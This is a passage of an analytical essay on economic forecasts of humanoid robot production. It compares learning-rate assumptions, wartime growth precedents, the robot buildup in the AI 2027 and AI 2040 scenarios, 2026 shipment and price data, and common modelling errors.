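Cheaper robots matter to this forecast only because they raise demand. A robot that works around the clock for three years puts in about 26,000 hours. Todd assumes that yearly maintenance costs a third of the purchase price, so a $10,000 robot costs about $0.76 an hour, plus three cents for electricity. With no learning at all, a $100,000 robot would still cost only $7.60 an hour, far less than a worker in a rich country. (Running the AI might add $10 an hour at first, but Todd expects that cost to become negligible within six years.)

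Maintenance could make robots much more expensive to run. A LessWrong commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* pointed out that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years. It would need 22 times as much maintenance as an average American car, perhaps costing 220% of its price every year. At that rate, a $100,000 robot would cost $29 an hour, about as much as the worker it replaces, while a $10,000 robot would cost $2.90. Demand would then depend heavily on how much learning lowers the price of robots. Todd had expected robots to need little maintenance over a life as short as three years.

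Other readers noted that robots have many more motors and joints than cars of the same weight, and that people would still want cars. Todd answered that half the car plants could still make half a billion robots a year. He was more concerned about materials, because he had seen a suggestion that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's lithium production. A reader of the original post thought cars were the wrong comparison and likened humanoids to surgical robots and chipmaking equipment, which workers still largely assemble by hand. That reader expected the scale-up to take 20 years.

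### Wartime growth rates

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also replied to Todd on LessWrong. He recalled that production of combat aircraft in the Second World War rose about tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. He guessed that a similar mobilization could raise humanoid robot output tenfold a year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. He thought the same increase would take about one year with superintelligent AI in charge. Todd replied that the wartime economies hadn't quite kept up tenfold growth for five years.

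Denain and Rivière collected growth rates for several such cases. The table shows how long output would take to grow from 10,000 to a billion a year at each rate.

| Case | Yearly growth in output | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.9-fold | 18 |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8-fold | 11 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 4.5-fold | 7.7 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.7-fold | 7.5 |
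| Kokotajlo's guess for humanoids | 10-fold | 5 |

Even the fastest wartime case grew less than half as fast as Kokotajlo's guess, and it lasted only about four years.

Denain and Rivière also found that the tightest constraint on production is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire output of these gears, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Building a factory takes six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though companies can refit a Western car plant in six to ten months.

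Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible, if a huge surge in demand begins at the end of 2027. They think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Todd's figure of one billion is a hundred times the top of their plausible range, but Denain and Rivière assume that human managers and workers run the expansion. They also assume that money is no obstacle, so their forecast needs no learning rate.

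Their figures for floor space cast doubt on Todd's estimate of how many robots converted car factories could make. They estimate that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, while car factories make about 0.1 cars. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of what Todd calculates by weight.

### The robot economy in AI 2027

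*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings, both with a rapid buildup of robots in special economic zones that have few regulations. In the ending where the AI race continues, the zones produce a million new robots a month by the end of 2028. In the ending where the leading company slows down, that company starts converting 10% of American car factories in February 2028. American plants make about a million cars a month, and the scenario assumes they could make one robot in place of each car, so the converted plants could make 100,000 robots a month. Forecasts within the story put output at a million a month by mid-2028.

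Denain and Rivière's floor-space figures are consistent with a ratio of one robot per car. Estimating by weight, as Todd does, gives about 940,000 robots a month from the same plants. The scenario's totals also include autonomous vehicles and specialized factory equipment, so they aren't forecasts of humanoid output.

Kokotajlo and colleagues take wartime conversion as their precedent and assume that a million superintelligent AI systems could do it about five times as fast. They call this a reasonable guess but say they are very uncertain. The number of robots in the scenario in 2028 depends more on the speed of conversion than on the cost of robots.

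The scenario gives no learning rate. Its new robots are cheaper to produce because superintelligent AI designs them, so costs fall through research instead of through cumulative output. The appendix on doubling times basically agrees with the industrial section of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which applies Wright's law to robots, but the appendix neither chooses a rate nor uses one in a calculation. In *Android Dreams*, another robot scenario, China's robot supply chains cut costs by 20% with each doubling of volume, which widens their lead over American ones.

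*AI 2027* bases its estimate of longer-run growth on car factories, which produce their own weight in cars in less than a year. It estimates that a self-sufficient robot economy would double in about a year, much like Forethought's estimate, and faster while robots can still trade with the human economy. Like Forethought, it also compares robots with living things, and it suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or even to half a day, as in some algae.

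The story's appendix describes growth speeding up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. An economy that doubles every 20 years would then double in just under eight months. If robot output grew at that pace from a million a month at the end of 2028, the world would have about 40 million of the new robots by early 2030, less than half the number of cars it makes in a year. Yet by then the robot economy in the story fills the special zones and large parts of the ocean. The story seems to need much faster growth than its appendix describes, and a 20% learning rate wouldn't make up the difference in so short a time.

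### The group's 2026 scenario

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario it presents as a recommendation instead of a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without that agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, about two years later than in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

The agreement limits growth in robot and computing production to fourfold a year, the rate at which humanoid output was already growing in Denain and Rivière's data. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on LessWrong, quotes passages in which the United States has a cap of 80 million robots in 2032 and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. The commentary's author would expect permits to cost more.

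The learning rate has little effect on the number of robots under such a cap. If manufacturers cut the cost of a robot from $20,000 to $10,000, buyers could bid $10,000 more for the permit, and the number of robots would stay the same. World output would still rise about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling about every 16 months, according to a footnote that one reader quotes.

### Humanoid output and prices in 2026

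Todd's starting figure of 10,000 robots a year is already out of date, but nobody knows the current figure precisely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts for the first half of 2026. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports another count, from the market research firm IDC. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) cites the highest count, from Zhang Feng, head of a Chinese industry body.

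| Count by | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 by Chinese companies |
| Zhang Feng | More than 40,000 by China |

Counts differ even for a single company. IDC credits AgiBot, the largest maker, with just over 8,600 robots, while AgiBot cites Counterpoint data showing 9,700, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

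Manufacturers' own totals provide a rough check on estimates of global humanoid production. AgiBot had made 20,000 humanoids by September, and its main rival, Unitree, had made about 18,000 by mid-August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). ChinaTechNews says the two companies together account for about three-quarters of shipments. If that share has always been the same, manufacturers worldwide had made around 50,000 humanoids by then, compared with about 21,000 by the end of 2025.

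IDC found that humanoid shipments were 5.3 times as high as a year earlier. Its count works out to about 4,000 a month, so shipments would have to grow about 7.5-fold a year to reach a million a month by the end of 2028. The target in *AI 2027* is easier to reach than this suggests because it also includes other kinds of robots.

Humanoid prices are also well below Todd's $100,000. Unitree sold five humanoids in 2023 at nearly 600,000 yuan (about $87,000) each and 410 in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, which draws on the company's prospectus. Their average price was 167,600 yuan (about $24,300) in the first nine months of 2025, according to KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree’s high gross margins?* Under Todd's rule, the cost wouldn't fall that far until the world made about 800,000 humanoids a year, roughly 50 times the output of 2025.

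This doesn't show that humanoids have an unusually high learning rate, because Unitree's first model was full-sized and most later ones are smaller and simpler. Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges* gives starting prices of 85,000 yuan for the medium-sized G1 and 29,900 yuan for the R1. Denain and Rivière note that most current humanoids can't do much useful work and that customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. A humanoid that could replace a factory worker might still cost $100,000.

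Prices probably kept falling in 2026. Unitree made more than twice as many humanoids by mid-August as it had sold in all of 2025, but its revenue for the first nine months rose by only 56%. Some of those robots may have been unsold, and the company also sells robot dogs.

### Which machines count as experience

Todd's calculation treats humanoids as a new product and counts no earlier machines as experience. If manufacturers have made 10,000 humanoids and go on to make 10 million in total, cumulative production doubles about ten times, which at a 20% learning rate cuts the cost by 89%. If a million comparable machines also count as experience, the combined total rises from 1.01 million to 11 million, which is only 3.4 doublings and cuts the cost by 54%.

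The next table repeats the calculation for other machines a modeller might count, starting from Todd's $100,000. The figure for industrial robots is from Deloitte, which predicted that the number installed would pass 5 million in 2025. The figures for robot dogs and wheeled robots are Denain and Rivière's estimates of one year's output, so the true totals are higher.

| Earlier machines counted | Doublings | Fall in cost | Final cost |
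|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 89% | $11,000 |
| 81,000 robot dogs | 6.8 | 78% | $22,000 |
| 1 million comparable machines | 3.4 | 54% | $46,000 |
| 5 million industrial robots | 1.6 | 30% | $70,000 |
| 33 million wheeled robots | 0.4 | 8% | $92,000 |

The choice of what to count changes the final cost by a factor of more than eight, even when the learning rate and the number of new humanoids stay the same.

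Counting more machines makes a forecast more cautious only if the learning rate stays the same, as when a modeller borrows solar energy's 20% rate. A rate estimated from one count doesn't fit a forecast that uses another, as with chips and transistors. The choice of which machines to count can matter a lot. Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids and 33,294 robot dogs from 2023 to 2025, according to its prospectus, as reported in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

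Unitree's cumulative humanoid sales doubled about ten times between the first five sales and the end of 2025, while the average price fell by 72%, which implies a learning rate of 12%. If robot dogs count too, starting with the 2,403 sold in 2022, cumulative sales doubled only about four times, and the same fall in price implies a learning rate of 27%. After another 10 million humanoids, the price would be about $6,000 at the 12% rate and about $2,000 at the 27% rate. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, because both are based on the prices of a changing mix of models from one company.

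Another way is to set a separate starting count for each part. Denain and Rivière estimate that a million humanoids a year would need less than 0.1% of the cameras the world makes, so camera makers would gain almost no experience from them. Those robots would also need six million planetary reducers, twice the current world output, so these gears could get much cheaper. If half of a humanoid's cost were in parts that robot production can't make cheaper, and the other half fell by 20% with each doubling, ten doublings would cut the cost of the whole robot by 45%, about half the decline that Todd's method gives.

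## What the models share and which assumptions move their results

Two of the eight analyses in the table below, one by Davidson and Hadshar and one by Todd, assume that goods get cheaper as producers make more of them. Three others tie falling costs to research, and the remaining three use no rate of cost decline. "Not stated" marks anything a source leaves out.

| Analysis | What lowers cost | Parameter and range | Source of the number | Goods covered | Limits | Published sensitivity |
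|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Takeoff speeds report* | Chip research | Return of 5.2 (4.3–7.1) | GPU prices and research spending, 2006–2022 | Computing | Physical ceiling, spending cap, release delay | Inputs varied singly, and 10,000 joint simulations |
| *GATE* | Chip research | Intended return of 5.2 (4.3–7.1) | Davidson's estimate | Computing | Physical ceiling, cost of rapid expansion | Selected runs, none for hardware returns |
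| *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* | Chip research, more factories | Return of about 4; rate for factories not stated | Davidson's estimate, then judgment | Chips and chip factories | Energy, build times | Three scenarios |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Cumulative output | Learning rate of 21% (13–50%) | Other industries | Robots, extended to all industry | Sunlight | Three learning rates |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion* | Nothing | Learning rate of zero | American industrial accounts | 398 sectors | Ores, fuel, construction time | Costs, delays and saving, added in turn |
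| Todd | Yearly output | Learning rate of 20% (5–40%) | Solar energy | Humanoids | Materials | Not stated |
| Denain and Rivière | Not stated | Not stated | Wartime growth, supply of parts | Five kinds of robot | Precision gears, build times | Ranges for output |
| *AI 2027* | Design by AI | Not stated | Wartime factory conversion | Robots and factory equipment | Speed of conversion | Not stated |

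The three research-based models all start from Davidson's figure of 5.2, so their agreement about chips adds no independent evidence. The table also has no separate learning rate for construction or machinery, which together make up 37% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, far more than robots do.

### Converting one parameter into another

Some of these parameters, such as the learning rate, the learning exponent and the number of doublings needed to halve costs, express the same quantity in different forms. The main risk is that papers use different conventions. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), for example, writes the exponent as a negative number and applies it to the average cost of all units instead of the cost of the next unit.

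Other conversions need more data.

| From | To | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in price | Learning rate | Growth of cumulative output |
| Yearly fall in price | Return to research | Growth of cumulative research |
| Return to research | Learning rate | Growth of both over the same period |
| Learning rate | How much each doubling of the stock shortens | Prior experience, and the share of total cost that falls |

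Suppose chip research has a return of 5.2 and cumulative research grows by 5% a year, so FLOP per dollar grows by 26%. If cumulative chip output grew by 40% a year, fitting Wright's law would give a learning rate of 41%. If it doubled every year instead, the learning rate would be 23%. Both conversions fail once research and output stop growing at those rates, which happens in a takeoff.

Some parameters can't be converted. A learning rate describes how cost changes, so it can't be used to work out how long the first doubling takes. A modeller also can't infer the penalty for parallel research from a return estimated over decades of steady spending. Davidson and colleagues are 80% confident that chip production would accelerate by itself, but that level of confidence is compatible with any positive learning rate.

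*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) uses a formula that has no fixed learning rate. It fits production organized by people to a scenario for 2025 to 2050, then models a hypothetical later process in which androids help build androids. The scenario data don't constrain this later process. Its productivity is proportional to e^(Ka), where a is the android population and K is a constant. The equivalent learning exponent is K × a, so it rises as the population grows. If it corresponded to a learning rate of 20% at one population, it would correspond to 89% at ten times that population.

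### Early and late doublings

The production loop shows when each assumption matters most. This table gives the time the stock of machines takes to grow eightfold, or double three times.

| Length of the first doubling | 10% learning rate | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 years | 1.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1 year | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 2 years | 5.4 years | 4.9 years | 4.4 years |

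Halving the first doubling time halves every total. Tripling the learning rate from 10% to 30% cuts the total time for three doublings by only 19%, because learning can't shorten the first doubling and has little time to affect the next two.

Published estimates of how long the first doubling takes also differ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that robots costing $100,000 each would earn enough to double their number in six months. Davidson and Hadshar use a year, and Binder gets about four years when the economy must start from today's mix of factories and wait for construction. For the first few doublings, a modeller therefore gains more from better estimates of robot productivity, reinvestment and construction time than from a better learning rate.

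Prior experience makes learning even less important at the start. If cumulative output is already 15 times the starting stock, three doublings take 2.9 years at a 20% learning rate, compared with three years without learning.

Early doublings can also shorten for reasons other than learning. In Binder's model, the second doubling takes about half as long as the first, even though technology stays fixed, because the economy has by then built more of the machinery factories it lacked. An analyst who fitted the production loop to those two doublings would find a learning rate of 50% when the true rate is zero.

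The learning rate matters more as doublings accumulate. Over ten doublings, raising it from 10% to 30% saves as much time as halving the first doubling time. By the fourth doubling, the stock already grows about twice as fast at a 30% learning rate as at 10%.

The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a measure from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who compares the length of each doubling of world output with the one before. Between 1100 and 1913, each of four doublings was two to three times as fast as the last. Each of the five since then was less than twice as fast, and one was slower. By the same measure, a 20% learning rate in the simple production loop makes each doubling 1.25 times as fast as the last, and making each one twice as fast requires a 50% rate.

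The most recent doubling of world output in that record took 19 years. Cutting the doubling time to one year through learning alone would take about 13 doublings at a 20% learning rate, by which time output would have grown roughly 9,000-fold. In models of an industrial explosion, nearly all of the cut comes from replacing human workers with machines, before learning has had much effect.

In Davidson's takeoff model, the return to hardware research also matters more later. Just after investors recognize AI's potential, the largest training run grows mainly because developers buy more chips and use a larger share of them. With cumulative research growing by 5% a year, raising the return from 4.3 to 7.1 increases the growth rate of effective compute by only about 9%. Once AI researchers raise the growth of cumulative research to 50% a year, the same change adds 140 percentage points to the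 yearly growth of FLOP per dollar. By then, physical limits and the time needed to produce new chips may matter more than the return.

### Counting one price trend twice

Research and production experience could each explain the same fall in prices. A modeller who estimates each effect from the full price trend and then adds the estimates counts the trend twice.

Robot prices show how large the error can be. Davidson and Hadshar cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently been falling by 40% a year. In Denain and Rivière's data, humanoid output was quadrupling every year. If production experience caused the whole fall in cost, the learning rate would be about 23%. If research caused it, costs would keep falling by 40% a year as long as research continued at its recent pace, regardless of output.

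Under either explanation alone, a robot costs 22% of its original price after three years of the same growth. A model that includes both at full strength puts the cost at 5%. That model would not reproduce the recent trend, so checking it against past prices would reveal the mistake. But a modeller who takes the research estimate from one publication and the learning rate from another may never run that check.

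*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that both a surge in technology and cumulative production will make robots cheaper. Including both effects is reasonable if each accounts for only part of the past decline in costs. An even split, like the one Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found for wartime production, would give a learning rate of about 12%, with costs also falling by about 23% a year for other reasons. Together, these rates reproduce the 40% decline, and faster production would still lower costs further.

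Davidson and Hadshar avoid adding the two effects by assuming that cumulative robot research doubles whenever the robot population does. They could still count some improvements twice, because their starting estimate includes a two- to fourfold gain from better management by AI, and better management also helped lower costs in the industries from which they take their learning rates. If AI makes those improvements at the start, fewer remain to gain from later experience.

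### Extrapolating beyond the data

Ten doublings of a mature industry's output go far beyond most historical records. The longest series that Nagy and colleagues used covers 39 years. In that time, cumulative output doubles a little over five times if it grows by 10% a year, as that of primary aluminum did, and fewer than two times if it grows by 3% a year.

Most products with many doublings on record, such as transistors, grew unusually fast. Their records show that a learning rate can stay steady through a very large expansion, but not that it would for steelworks or cement plants.

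A good fit over several doublings can't show which formula will hold later. At a 20% learning rate, the growth rate of the machine stock rises by 25% with each doubling. Suppose it instead rose by 25% of its initial value each time. The next table compares the two rules, assuming the first doubling takes one year under both.

| | Growth rate rises by a fixed percentage | Growth rate rises by a fixed amount |
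|---|---|---|
| Time for three doublings | 2.44 years | 2.47 years |
| Time for ten doublings | 4.5 years | 5.4 years |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 7 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Length of the thirtieth doubling | 14 hours | 6 weeks |

Only the fixed-percentage rule leads to a singularity. After three doublings, however, the forecasts differ by less than two weeks, which is too little to distinguish them with any realistic data. By the thirtieth doubling, the doubling times differ by a factor of almost 80.

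In the continuous version of the fixed-amount rule, which Ord analyzes, the quantity grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord argues that economists would see this as a rare exception between exponential growth and a singularity only if they had already assumed that growth depends on a power of the current level. Wright's law makes that assumption, so a model based on it can't be used to test whether a singularity would follow.

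Extrapolating output is just as risky. Denain and Rivière calculate that if the 2022–2025 trend continued, humanoid production would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. That would take about 12 more doublings, but the record covers only about six. Their own plausible range for the end of 2030 is 5 to 10 million a year.

### Lessons that take time

Under Wright's law, a thousand robots made in a week produce as much learning as a thousand made over a year. This is reasonable for some lessons. A fault that occurs once in 10 million hours of operation will take about six weeks to appear among 10,000 robots, but could appear within an hour among 10 million. Davidson and Hadshar defend their assumption about research on similar grounds, arguing that twice as many robots provide twice the opportunity to gather data and run experiments.

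Other lessons depend on how long each machine has been running. If a bearing wears out after 10,000 hours, engineers must wait almost 14 months to see it fail in normal use, however many robots they have. They can test some parts faster by running them at higher loads or temperatures, but those tests may miss faults that appear only under ordinary conditions.

A delay in applying lessons from production slows growth little while output doubles slowly, but more as doublings get shorter. Suppose factories apply the lessons from each machine a year after it is built. With a 20% learning rate and a first doubling of one year, ten doublings take 5.5 years, compared with 4.5 without the delay. The tenth takes 13 weeks instead of 7, because factories are still using lessons from a much smaller stock of machines.

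The delay would be more serious if doublings became much faster. With a steady doubling time of one month, factories would be using lessons from 12 doublings earlier, and costs would be about 15 times as high as Wright's law implies, which would make monthly doublings hard to sustain. Ord's argument about generation time also applies here, because a fixed delay in learning rules out a singularity in the production loop.

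The wartime records are the best available evidence on learning during rapid growth. Output of the fastest-growing products among Denain and Rivière's cases, American tanks and synthetic rubber, doubled about every five and a half months. The records therefore provide some evidence about doublings that take several months, but no direct evidence about doublings that take days or weeks. AI could shorten the delay through better simulation and faster redesign, but historical learning rates don't show by how much.

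### Varying the assumptions together

None of the 2025 and 2026 models in the table comes with a published analysis that varies the starting doubling time, learning rate, prior experience and construction delays together. Davidson and Hadshar vary the learning rate alone when they extrapolate to the fastest doubling times, and Binder holds technology fixed and adds complications. In their 2026 work on innovation networks, Davidson and colleagues test whether bottlenecks overturn their result, but only in a simple simulation based on recent AI trends.

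The closest example is still Davidson's set of 10,000 simulations from 2023, which vary returns to research along with many other inputs but don't include learning from production. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which also provides an online version in which users can change the parameters.

*Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* already includes learning as an uncertain input in its cost estimates for individual power plants. It applies learning only to parts that should benefit from repeated manufacture, such as magnet modules and standardized buildings. A model of an industrial explosion could do the same, with separate learning-rate ranges for robots, machine tools, buildings and power stations.

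The result depends on how the inputs are related, as well as on the range chosen for each one. Suppose the first doubling takes between six months and two years, and the learning rate is between 10% and 30%. The table shows the range of results in two extreme cases.

| Relationship between the inputs | Three doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Faster starts go with faster learning | 1.1–5.4 years | 1.6–13 years |
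| Faster starts go with slower learning | 1.4–4.4 years | 3.3–6.5 years |

With ten doublings, the longest time is eight times the shortest in the first case and twice the shortest in the second. Independent inputs could produce all of these results, but the most extreme ones would be less likely than in the first case.

Either relationship is plausible. More capable AI could make the first robot factories more productive and find later improvements faster, which would widen the range. But if AI makes the easiest improvements before the first factory opens, a fast start could leave less to learn, which would narrow the range.

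Correlation between errors has a similar effect on estimates of research loops. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of each loop by multiplying the strengths of its links, such as how much AI improves with better algorithms and how much research on algorithms speeds up with better AI. If each of two links is uncertain by a factor of two, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 when the errors are independent and by a factor of four when they always go in the same direction. The uncertainty disappears if the errors exactly offset each other.

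Historical data can also rule out many combinations of values that look reasonable separately. In *GATE*, the exponent on hardware research spending has a default of 0.14 and a range of 0.0625 to 1. Raising only this exponent to 1 would multiply the starting growth rate of hardware efficiency by almost 3 billion. The constant in the equation would have to fall to compensate, but the lowest value in its stated range is only about 1/190 of the default. A joint analysis would have to recalculate the constant from recent growth for every combination of exponents, or most of its simulations would start with growth rates that don't match the historical data.

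Better data could narrow the ranges. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The equivalent data for robots would be production costs for an unchanged robot model, cumulative output, and research spending over the same months. If output growth varied enough, analysts could begin to separate the effect of making more robots from the effect of designing better ones.
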